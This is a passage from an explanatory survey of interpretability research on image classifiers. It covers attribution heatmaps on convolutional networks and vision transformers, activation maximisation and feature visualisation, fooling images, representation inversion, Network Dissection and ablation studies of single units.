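Researchers still disagree about whether transparency makes networks less accurate. Stefani and colleagues write that networks become less transparent as they become more capable, and conclude that complex tasks require networks that people can't understand. Yet they also cite an object detector that must verify an object's named parts before making a prediction, and report that this requirement made it more accurate.

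### Convolutional networks and vision transformers compared

Nearly all the tests above used convolutional networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each. One network was the convolutional ResNet-50, and the others were vision transformers of several designs, including a hybrid with convolutional layers.

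Localisation was measured in two ways. The *pointing game* checks whether the heatmap's brightest pixel lies inside a box around the object. The objects are large, so a random pixel falls inside the box 61% of the time. The second, stricter measure is the share of the heatmap's total brightness inside the object's exact outline. For a random map, this share is 0.18.

| Network | Grad-CAM, pointing game | Grad-CAM, share inside outline | VarGrad, share inside outline |
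|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 (standard vision transformer) | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B (attention within local windows) | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| EfficientViT-B2 (a cheaper, linear form of attention) | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM worked well on most of the transformers but failed on EfficientViT. This network still has a 7 by 7 grid of activations for Grad-CAM to use, but they vary much less from place to place than Swin-B's do. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the linear attention, which mixes information from the whole picture into every cell. The table also shows that the pointing game is a lenient test, since Swin-B gets a perfect score even though about half of its map's brightness is outside the object.

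The researchers ranked the methods by pointing-game score on each network and compared the rankings to see whether results from one network carry over to another. The average correlation between two networks was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Between ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer, it was only 0.17, so a method's success on one type of network is a weak guide to how it will do on the other. The networks ranged from about 9 million to 88 million weights, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of design and size.

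Stability varied too. Grad-CAM++ was among the most stable methods on ResNet-50, but on ViT-B/16 small changes to a photograph could greatly alter its heatmap. In a repeat test on 100 photographs, the heatmaps typically changed about ten times as much on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50, and for a few photographs the change was hundreds of times larger than that.

Localisation and stability don't show whether a heatmap is faithful, for the same reason that Simonyan and colleagues' localisation contest didn't. So Nishankar and colleagues also hid random sets of pixels and checked whether the score changed more when the heatmap had marked those pixels as important. The average correlation between the pixels' marked importance and the change in score was between −0.07 and 0.09 for every method on every network, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). To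 save computing time, the researchers used 20 random sets per photograph instead of the software's usual 100, and they warn that other settings might separate the methods better.

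## How did researchers make images that show what a unit responds to?

Even a faithful heatmap explains the network's response to only one photograph. A simple way to study a unit more generally is to run many photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* that the viewer then has to guess what these photographs have in common, and that only part of each one may have activated the unit. They proposed computing an image from scratch that activates the unit as strongly as possible.

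### Activation maximisation

Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal named the method *activation maximisation*. Their program starts with random pixels and changes them in small steps along the gradient until the unit's activation stops rising.

The search needs a limit, because doubling every pixel also doubles a filter's weighted sum, and the activation could grow forever. The program therefore rescales the image after each step:

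x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

Here a(x) is the unit's activation for image x, ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is the average of ‖x‖ over the training images. For a first-layer unit, the resulting image is a scaled copy of the unit's filter, so the method is useful only in higher layers.

Erhan and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of network that had learned from unlabelled images, either handwritten digits or 12-pixel-wide patches of photographs. For some third-layer units the search produced shapes like incomplete digits, and for others it produced corners. The researchers ran the search from nine random starting images for each unit and were surprised that most runs ended in roughly the same picture, since a third-layer unit's activation could easily have had many separate peaks. They also fed the images back into the network and found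 that each one mostly activated the unit it was made for.

With patches 20 pixels wide, different starting images no longer led to the same result, and the researchers doubted that one simple picture could represent a high-level unit in a network trained on large images.

### Faces and cats without labels

A group from Google and Stanford soon applied the method to much larger images. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a network with a billion weights on 10 million frames, each 200 pixels square and taken from a different YouTube video. Training took three days on 1,000 machines. The network was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input, so it was trained without labels describing what the frames showed.

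The researchers then searched for a unit that responded to faces. They ran 37,000 test pictures through the network, about a third of them faces, and checked how well each unit separated the faces from the rest. The best unit was right on 81.7% of the pictures. Always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters scored 74%. When the researchers retrained the network without the frames that had detectable faces, the best unit's score fell to 72.5%. Other units reached about 75% for cat faces and 77% for human bodies, while simple filters reached at most about 68%.

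Activation maximisation, again with a fixed ‖x‖, produced a ghostly human face for the first unit and a cat's face for the second. These pictures look more conclusive than the scores. The cat unit was right about three times in four, while always answering "no" would have been right two times in three. It responds more to cats than to most other things, but it is a poor cat detector. The picture shows the input that activates the unit most, but not how many other inputs activate it almost as strongly.

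### Images of a class

Le and colleagues needed labelled test pictures to find their face unit. In a classifier, each output unit already has a label, so Simonyan and colleagues could ask directly for an image of a goose or a dumbbell. In 2013 they became the first to do this for ImageNet classifiers, in the same paper as their saliency maps. They replaced the fixed size with a penalty:

I* = arg max S_c(I) − λ‖I‖².

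Almost all later methods are variations on the general form of this objective,

x* = arg max a(x) − λR(x),

where R(x) is a *regulariser*, a number that is large for images the researchers consider implausible, and λ sets how much it counts. One step of the search is

x ← x + η (∂a/∂x − λ ∂R/∂x),

where η is the step size.

For example, take a filter two pixels wide with weights +1 and −1, and a starting image of (0.8, 0.6), which has an activation of 0.2. The gradient of the activation is (1, −1). With R(x) = ‖x‖² and λ = 0.5, the gradient of the penalty is (0.8, 0.6), the image itself, which leaves (0.2, −1.6). A step of η = 0.5 changes the image to (0.9, −0.2) and raises the activation to 1.1. Further steps bring the image to (1, −1), where the two gradients cancel and the search stops. (Negative values are possible because the program usually subtracts the average training image first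 and adds it back at the end.)

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score rather than the probability, because a class can become more probable without its own score rising. If "leopard" and "jaguar" both have a score of 2 and no other label matters, each has a probability of 0.5. Raising the leopard score to 3 makes "leopard" 73% probable, but so does lowering the jaguar score to 1, and the viewer learns nothing about leopards from that. They also tried maximising the probability, but the images were less clear. *Feature Visualization* later found the same but suggested another possible cause, that the softmax function makes the search harder.

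The class images contained recognisable fragments, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, often repeated across a picture that made no sense as a whole.

### Why the images fill with noise

Penalising large pixel values does little to make an image look natural. Without a stronger restriction, activation maximisation on a deep network mostly produces fine-grained patterns that look like static.

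One reason is the number of pixels. AlexNet takes 150,528 input numbers. Suppose they run from 0 to 1 and the gradient of a class score averages 0.01 in size for each. Changing every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score should increase it by about 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 15, enough to give almost any label the highest score. That direction varies erratically from one pixel to the next, so the result looks like noise.

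The structure of the network is another reason for these patterns. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, it covers pixels 1–3, then 3–5, then 5–7. It covers pixels 3 and 5 twice but pixel 4 only once, so the backward pass adds up more terms for every second pixel. In two dimensions this gives a checkerboard. *Feature Visualization* identifies such steps, along with pooling, as an important source of the patterns, but says nobody fully understands them.

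In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed that a network can confidently label images that people can't recognise. They used a copy of AlexNet and made images in three ways. Gradient ascent on the class probability produced mostly unrecognisable images that the network labelled with 99.99% confidence. The other two methods used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient because it changes images at random and keeps the highest-scoring one for each class.

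| How the algorithm stored an image | Generations | Median confidence over the 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| As separate pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| As a formula that favours symmetry and repetition | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Even the separate pixels, which looked like television static, reached at least 99% confidence for 45 classes.

The patterned images contained features of the objects they were labelled as. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. In many images, repetition raised the network's confidence, which fell slightly when the researchers erased some copies of a repeated element. Some images also transferred between networks. AlexNet gave the same top label to 20.7% of the images evolved for InceptionV1.

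Nguyen and colleagues explained this by arguing that a classifier learns to tell the classes apart, so to be labelled a baseball, an image needs only the features that distinguish baseballs from the other 999 classes. A model that also estimated how likely an image was to occur could reject such pictures, but in 2014 no model of that kind worked well on ImageNet photographs.

They also tried adding the fooling images to the training set with their own label. Networks for handwritten digits were still easy to fool after 15 rounds. For ImageNet, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, though this was partly because the new network had learned to spot the algorithm's style. It gave the "fooling image" label to 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred with the same kind of formula.

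A high activation is therefore not enough to make an image informative. Researchers had to decide which images to allow, and most of the progress after 2014 came from better ways to do so.

### Rebuilding a photograph from its activations

A network's activations for a real photograph provide a different target. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, took all the activations in one layer for a photograph x₀, written Φ(x₀), and searched for an image that would reproduce them:

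x* = arg min ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x).

Searching for an image that reproduces a layer's activations is called *inverting* the representation. Where the reconstruction differs from the original image, either the layer has discarded information or the search has failed to recover it.

Their main regulariser was *total variation*, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

R(x) = Σ ((x_i,j+1 − x_i,j)² + (x_i+1,j − x_i,j)²)^(β/2).

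For a single row of pixels, it gives these penalties:

| Pixels | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1 (fine stripes) | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 (one edge) | 1 | 1 |
| 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 (gradual change) | 1 | ⅓ |

Setting β to either 1 or 2 penalises fine stripes most, even though the stripes have the same pixel values as the edge in a different order. With β = 1, the penalty for a sharp change is no larger than for a gradual one, and the reconstructions had isolated bright spikes. Setting β = 2 removed the spikes but blurred real edges.

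Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of a close copy of AlexNet for 100 photographs. For each layer, they reconstructed images that produced nearly the same activations there as the original photograph. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers grew blurrier with depth but were still recognisable as the original. Those from the last layers were rearrangements of its parts. For example, a flamingo came back as several flamingos, or pieces of them, at different positions and sizes.

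Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the error as the distance between the activations of the reconstructed image and those of the original photograph, relative to the typical distance between the activations of different photographs. Increasing λ, the strength of the regulariser, a hundredfold raised the average error from 5.3% to 8.5% for the last layer and from 10.0% to 40.8% for the first. With a weak regulariser, the activations matched closely, but the image barely resembled a photograph. They chose the strength for each layer partly by eye and used the strongest setting for the deepest layers, so the pictures that seem to show what those layers retain depend most on the regulariser.

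*Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) trained a second network to turn activations back into photographs. This network learned what photographs look like during training, so the method didn't need a hand-written regulariser. Once trained, the network took about 5 milliseconds to produce a reconstruction.

### Blur, jitter and DeepDream

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, went back to single units. They wrote the restriction as an operation r that the program applies to the image after each step, instead of as a penalty:

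x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x).

This is more flexible, because some useful operations don't correspond to any penalty. They combined four:

- shrinking all pixel values slightly, which has the same effect as Simonyan and colleagues' penalty
- blurring the image every few steps, which removes fine patterns before they build up
- setting faint pixels to zero
- setting pixels to zero if they contribute little to the activation.

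The researchers chose the strengths by trying random combinations and looking at the results.

They released the method with a program that shows every channel's response to a live webcam picture, next to the synthetic images and the photographs that activate the channel most. The top nine photographs for one fifth-layer channel showed only dogs' faces. Using the webcam, they found that the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket, and its synthetic images partly showed this too.

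In June 2015 Alexander Mordvintsev, Chris Olah and Mike Tyka of Google published the images that became known as DeepDream. They usually started from a photograph, and their target was a whole layer:

x* = arg max Σ a_i(x)², summed over every unit i in the layer.

Because each activation is squared, the gradient of each term is 2a_i times the gradient of a_i. The gradient of a unit with an activation of 3 therefore gets three times the weight of one with an activation of 1. The search amplifies whatever the layer has already detected, so a cloud that slightly resembles a dog turns into a dog. Google's announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* later described DeepDream as showing what is "interesting to the network", as opposed to what individual neurons do.

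The same Google post also included class images, and the ones for "dumbbell" exposed a mistake. They included a muscular arm, presumably because the training photographs rarely showed a dumbbell on its own.

DeepDream's lasting technical contribution was *jitter*, which shifts the image by a small, random number of pixels before each step. Suppose a neuron responds to eight pixels that alternate between +1 and −1, and the image matches this pattern, giving an activation of 8. Shifting the image by one pixel (with the last pixel moving round to the front) reverses every value and gives −8. If the pattern is four pixels of +1 followed by four of −1, the same shift lowers the activation only to 4. Over many random shifts, fine patterns cancel out while broad ones remain. Google also built up the image at several sizes, from coarse to fine.

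### Learned generators

Blur and jitter prevent noise, but they don't make an image look like a photograph. In 2016 Anh Nguyen, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a *generator*, a network trained to turn a list of numbers z (a *code*) into a realistic picture G(z). They left the pixels alone and searched for the best code:

z* = arg max a(G(z)) − λ‖z‖².

The gradient passes back through the classifier and then through the generator to z. Every step produces an image the generator can make, so the search no longer produces static. The results were far more realistic than earlier ones. A second method from the same year combined the search with random sampling to get many different images for one class.

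The realism makes the images harder to interpret. Suppose a unit responds only to fur. A generator trained on photographs rarely produces fur without an animal, so the image may show a complete dog, and the viewer can't tell that the unit doesn't respond to the head or legs. *Feature Visualization* makes this objection to all learned priors. It places the methods on a scale from unrestricted search to real photographs from the data set. A stronger prior gives a clearer picture, but less of that picture comes from the network under study.

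### *Feature Visualization*

Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert wrote *Feature Visualization* in 2017 and aimed for clear images from the weaker end of this scale, without a generator. They studied InceptionV1 and began by separating the possible targets:

| Target | What the search maximises |
|---|---|
| Neuron | One channel's activation at one position |
| Channel | The same channel's activation, summed over all positions |
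| Layer (DeepDream) | The squared activations of the whole layer |
| Class score | A class's output before the softmax |
| Class probability | A class's output after the softmax |

They used the channel target for most of their images, so the same pattern often repeats across the whole picture. Targets can also be added together. Maximising a unit for black-and-white images and a unit for mosaics together gave a black-and-white mosaic.

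To keep noise out of the image, the researchers altered it slightly before each of 2,560 steps. Their program shifted it by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Only patterns that kept the activation high despite these changes could build up.

Their other main technique changed how the program stores the image. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones a few pixels wide. Each wave has a *magnitude* (how strong it is) and a *phase* (where its peaks are). This description is called the Fourier transform. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones. The program stored an adjustable number z_f for each frequency f (the number of times the wave repeats across the picture) and multiplied it by a fixed scale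 s_f, based on how strong that frequency typically is:

x = F⁻¹(s_f z_f),

where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. The objective stays the same, and so do the images that maximise it, but the search takes a different route. In plain gradient ascent, the scale enters once when the program computes the gradient for z_f and again when it turns z_f back into pixels, so a wave changes in proportion to s_f². If s_f is 1/f, a wave ten times as fine changes a hundred times more slowly. Broad shapes form first, and fine detail appears only where the gradient keeps pushing for it. The researchers treated colours similarly. Red, green and blue values rise and fall together in photographs, so the program adjusted three uncorrelated mixtures of them.

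Blurring the image suppresses real edges along with noise, whereas the new parameterisation only makes both develop more slowly. Olah and colleagues weren't sure whether it just sped up the search or also steered it towards more natural results. The activation was still rising slowly after very long runs, which suggests that the search had not finished. But even with all other regularisation switched off, the new parameterisation reduced the noise.

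A single image can also be misleading because it shows only one of the things a unit responds to. Earlier researchers had dealt with this by starting the search from different photographs. Olah and colleagues instead produced several images at once and added a term to the objective that rewards them for being different. For each image, the program computes a table of which channels are active together:

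G_ij = Σ_xy a_i(x, y) a_j(x, y).

The added term is

C = −Σ cos(G_a, G_b), summed over all pairs of images a and b,

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two tables have the same proportions. Since the sums in G ignore position, moving the same pattern elsewhere doesn't count as a difference.

For one channel, the ordinary method produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes, but all had a similar furry texture, which suggested that the channel responded to the texture. Photographs that activated the channel supported this reading, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. However, the diversity term can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, simply because they make the images different. For some channels, the images showed things unrelated to each other, such as cats and cars,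 and researchers later argued at length about what this meant.

The researchers published images for every channel of InceptionV1, along with their software. Google's summary of *Feature Visualization* describes a progression from edges in the early layers to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. Like nearly all earlier researchers, they judged the images by eye, which weakens the images as evidence about what the units do. The first experiments on whether the images help people predict a unit's behaviour came years later.

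### Fixing the magnitudes

The 2017 recipe worked less well on newer and deeper networks, including vision transformers. In 2023 Thomas Fel and colleagues responded with *magnitude-constrained optimisation* (MACO). It also describes the image as waves, but fixes the magnitude of each wave at its average over ImageNet photographs and searches only over the phases φ:

φ* = arg max a(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})),

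where r is the fixed list of magnitudes. There is no penalty and no λ to adjust. Fine waves can't grow stronger than they are in an average photograph, so they can't take over the picture.

This is a fairly weak prior, since the phases hold most of the information about where edges and shapes are. It prevents an image from having too much fine detail but doesn't keep that detail out of meaningless places. Fel and colleagues still used random crops and added noise during the search to make the result more robust.

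### From one image to a distribution

In May 2026, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, questioned the search for a single best image. Maximising a(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

exp(a(x) − λR(x)).

Using a regulariser R(x) with weight λ amounts to assuming that the probability of a natural image is proportional to exp(−λR(x)). This assumption is badly wrong for a regulariser as simple as total variation. The most probable image can also be untypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that sequence is extremely unlikely to occur.

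Zhou and colleagues therefore look for a whole distribution of images, q. It should stay as close as possible to the distribution of natural images, p, while reaching a chosen average activation m:

q* = arg min KL(q‖p), subject to an average activation of at least m under q.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from p. The solution is

q(x) = p(x) exp(βa(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and β is larger for a larger m.

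An invented example with four kinds of image shows what this does:

| Kind of image | Share of natural images | Activation | Share of q if β = 2 | Share of q if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern absent | 90% | 0 | 43% | 0% |
| Pattern faint | 9% | 1 | 31% | 0.01% |
| Pattern clear | 1% | 2 | 26% | 31% |
| Static that excites the unit | 0.0001% | 3 | 0.02% | 69% |

Activation maximisation would select the static. With β = 2, the method shows the clear pattern far more often than chance and almost never shows static. With β = 10, static appears again, so choosing β still involves the trade-off.

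Nobody can write down p for real images, so Zhou and colleagues use a *diffusion model*, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it gradually. At each step, they also adjust the picture slightly to raise the activation. They tested this on DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, and made images for learned features rather than single units. The features came from a variant of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a few active entries from a long list.

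For 100 of these features, they adjusted MACO and a method that controls a diffusion model through text prompts until both reached activations similar to the new method's. Four people, who didn't know which method had made which images, then rated how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared concept. On a scale from 1 to 4, the new method averaged 2.92, the text-prompt method 1.95 and MACO 1.92.

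The raters judged whether they could see a common concept, not whether it was the right one. This test favours generators that make clean, realistic pictures. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images can hide unnatural patterns that the model does respond to. Their method is also slower than activation maximisation and needs more memory.

### Looking inside image generators

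Also in May 2026, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied the method to a diffusion model itself in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*. They studied one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes images from text. The model works on a compressed version of the picture, the *latent* z, which a separate decoder turns into pixels. They searched over the latent because passing the gradient through the decoder as well was about ten times slower and added more checkerboard noise.

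A diffusion model expects a different amount of noise at each stage of its work, so their program can add the right amount before each step. The objective becomes

z* = arg max a_t(√ᾱ_t z + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε) − λR(z),

where a_t is the feature's activation at stage t, ε is fresh random noise, and ᾱ_t falls as the expected noise increases. The penalty R combines familiar regularisers with two new ones. One penalises latent values beyond ±3, which the decoder rarely met in training and turns into garish colours. The other keeps the average of the values near 0 and their standard deviation near 1.

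The starting image mattered more than any of this. Every test that started from random noise produced only noise. Szokalski and Modrzejewski therefore had the model generate a picture while they artificially boosted the feature, then started the search from that picture.

Their best example suggests that the pattern in the final image comes from the search rather than from the starting image. One sparse-autoencoder feature produced strokes running from top left to bottom right at every stage they tried and from every starting image, even though the starting images had no consistent diagonals. The training images that activated the feature most had no object in common, and their diagonal layout was hard to notice until the synthetic images drew attention to it.

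Single channels of the same layer gave much less coherent images than the learned features, and one channel's image mixed eyes, paws, feathers and fur. The researchers judged all the results by eye and adjusted their settings on only 30 channels and 30 features. The diagonal images also pushed the feature to activations of 7 or more, although its usual maximum was 3 to 4, so even the clearest images show the feature in a state that the model hardly ever reaches by itself.

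## Do single units stand for things people can name?

Feature visualisation usually targets one unit, on the assumption that single units are the right things to look at. But researchers can also treat a layer's activations as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Each unit is one direction in that space, and there are infinitely many others, each a weighted sum of several units.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested whether the units' own directions are special. They ran pictures through a network and collected the ones that maximised

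φ(x) · v,

where φ(x) is the list of activations in one layer for picture x. If v is 1 for one unit and 0 for all the others, this finds that unit's top pictures. The researchers also tried random values of v. In a digit classifier, the top pictures for one unit shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a rounded top stroke. Random directions in AlexNet also produced sets of photographs that seemed to belong together. Szegedy and his co-authors concluded that the meaning is in the space as a whole and not in individual units. They judged this by eye, from a short row of top pictures for each direction.

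### Object detectors in a scene classifier

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues at MIT soon found units that looked very much like detectors of particular things (*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, 2014). They studied a network with AlexNet's design, trained on 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories. The labels named scenes, such as "bedroom" and "art gallery", and nothing in the training data marked a bed or a painting.

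The researchers first checked that objects mattered to the network. They removed objects from photographs one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least lowered the network's score for the correct scene, and stopped when the network got the scene wrong. Beds were among the last things left in 87% of bedroom photographs, and paintings in 81% of art gallery photographs.

They then paid online workers to describe the units. For each unit, a worker saw the 60 image regions that activated it most, wrote down what they had in common, and marked any that didn't fit. About 60% of the units in each layer got a description that fitted more than three quarters of their regions. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 141 detected objects, including 15 for buildings, nine for people and six for different kinds of lamp.

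The number of units that detected an object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was in scene photographs, but at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it was the best clue. So the network had mostly learned to detect objects that help tell scenes apart.

This didn't refute Szegedy's group. The workers also saw only top images, and nobody asked them to describe random directions for comparison.

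### Measuring the match

In *Network Dissection* (2017), David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues replaced the human judges with a measurement. They merged several existing image collections into one with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept.

The method runs all these images through the network and records a unit's activation at every position. It sets a threshold T that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, enlarges each activation map to the size of its image, and marks the area above T. This area is the unit's mask, M. The method then compares M with the mask L of each concept by *intersection over union*:

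IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|, summed over the images.

Suppose a unit's mask has 60 pixels, the mask for "dog" has 200, and they share 40. Together they cover 60 + 200 − 40 = 220 pixels, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 40/220 ≈ 0.18. The unit gets the label of its best-matching concept and counts as a detector if the IoU is above 0.04, so this one is a dog detector.

The cut-off is lenient. In this example the unit would still pass if only 11 of its 60 pixels were on dogs (11/249 ≈ 0.044). For very common concepts, though, the method is too strict. If a colour covers 20% of all pixels, a unit can't score above about 0.005/0.2 = 0.025 for it, however precisely the unit detects it. Bau and Zhou's team reported that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. They also warned that a unit scores badly if it detects something that isn't on the list of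 concepts.

They compared the labels with people's judgements of units in an AlexNet trained on scenes. The percentages below cover only the units that people could describe.

| Layer | Units people could describe | Raters accepted the human description | Raters accepted the automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
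| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Even in the fifth layer, raters accepted the automatic label for only about 54% of all units (0.71 × 194/256).

In a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) ranked five network designs by how many different concepts their last convolutional layer detected. ResNet detected the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, InceptionV1 and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than those trained on ImageNet. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour.

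The ranking partly reflects size, since a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. When the researchers tripled AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units, the layer detected many more concepts, although the network's accuracy fell by about half a percentage point.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit detected aeroplanes, although the network had been trained only on scene labels such as "runway" and "hangar". On ImageNet photographs, which were not in its training data, a threshold on this unit's activation separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

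### Rotating a layer

*Network Dissection* also made it possible to test the claim about random directions. The researchers took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and applied a random rotation Q, which replaces each unit with a weighted sum of all of them. If f(x) is the original layer and g is the rest of the network, then

g(f(x)) = g(Qᵀ(Qf(x))).

Rotating a layer does not change the network's answers if the next step undoes the rotation. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts than the original, but it should have matched about as many if random directions were as meaningful as single units. Partial rotations gave results in between.

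A layer with two units shows how Szegedy's group could have got a different impression. Suppose one unit responds to dogs with activations of up to 10, and the other to cars with activations of up to 6. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees gives a new unit, (dog + car)/√2, which reaches 7.1 on dogs and 4.2 on cars. The pictures that activate it most are all dogs, so it looks like a dog detector, but it also responds to cars. Zhou and Bau's team found real cases like this. In one, the top images for a random direction consistently showed heads, but over the whole collection the direction overlapped with heads less than the best single unit did.

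The rotation experiment is good evidence that units are more meaningful than random directions. It doesn't show that they are the best directions, because a carefully chosen combination of units might match a concept better than any single unit. It also doesn't show that a network needs nameable units. When the researchers retrained the last layers of AlexNet on a rotated layer, the network reached 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% without the rotation. Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activations, slightly improved accuracy but greatly reduced the number of detectors.

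### Removing units

A unit can match a concept without the network relying on it. Researchers usually test for reliance with *ablation*, which means setting the unit's activation to zero for every picture and measuring how much worse the network does.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this at DeepMind with three networks, trained on digits, small photographs and ImageNet. They scored each unit by how strongly it favoured one class:

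selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. For example, a unit that averages 3 on leopards and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

Morcos and colleagues found that removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing others. The correlation between selectivity and harm was 0.095 for the digit network and −0.428 for the network trained on small photographs, where the selective units were, if anything, less important. They warned that methods based on selective units, including activation maximisation, may be misleading.

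However, a unit can be easy to name without favouring one class. A wheel detector would have low class selectivity, because cars, buses and bicycles all have wheels. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features, so their result doesn't show that nameable units are unimportant.

The MIT group replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018). They agreed that removing one unit hardly affects overall accuracy, but found large effects on particular classes. Removing a bed detector from a scene classifier lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 percentage points for bedrooms and 23 for youth hostels. Overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes, so a loss of 23 points in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points.

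The result is convincing because the classes harmed most by removing a unit fit what that unit detected. Removing a waterfall detector, for instance, most impaired recognition of waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. Harm alone would be weak evidence, since the worst-affected of 365 classes will always show some. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some units mattered to most classes, some only to particular classes, and some to none.

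Bau and colleagues then removed groups of units from the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. For each scene class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one harmed the network's performance on the training photographs, then used other photographs to measure the effect of removing groups. The four most important units for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed, out of 512 | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Naming the scene, all 365 classes |
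|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| (Guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

The network could barely recognise ski resorts without the 20 units most important for that class, but it did almost as well as before with only those 20. The pattern was similar for the other classes. The units that mattered to many classes also tended to match concepts best. Morcos and colleagues' measure would not show this, because it gives higher scores to units that respond more strongly to one class than to others.

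Bau and colleagues also applied the method to a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing 20 tree units eliminated more than half of the tree pixels, and the network filled in the parts of the buildings that the trees had hidden.

### The demand for falsifiable claims

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos objected that ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units, because it removes a unit only after the network has learned to work with it. Ablation can also make an important property look unimportant, since removing one unit has little effect if several do the same job.

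Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. They added average selectivity to the loss, with a constant α that determines whether training encourages or discourages it:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity.

Discouraging selectivity raised one network's accuracy by more than two percentage points. In another, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, lowered accuracy by only about two points. Encouraging selectivity made every network tested perform worse.

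So networks can do well without class-selective units. This doesn't contradict the ski-resort result, which concerns what a normally trained network uses. It again leaves open whether networks need units for features such as snow.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argued that attractive pictures and easily named units give researchers a feeling of understanding that they too rarely test. It gave "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network) as an example of a claim that nothing could refute, because "foundation" has no precise meaning. Predicting that such neurons exist is only slightly better, since a network might contain them without using them.

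If single units matter, removing a curve detector should reduce accuracy on round objects, and removing a more selective detector should reduce it more. If the network relies more on combinations of units, removing the direction that best represents curves should do more damage than removing any single unit. The ski-resort experiment comes close to testing the first prediction, but it involved removing only units, so it can't show whether combinations matter more.

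### From units to chosen directions

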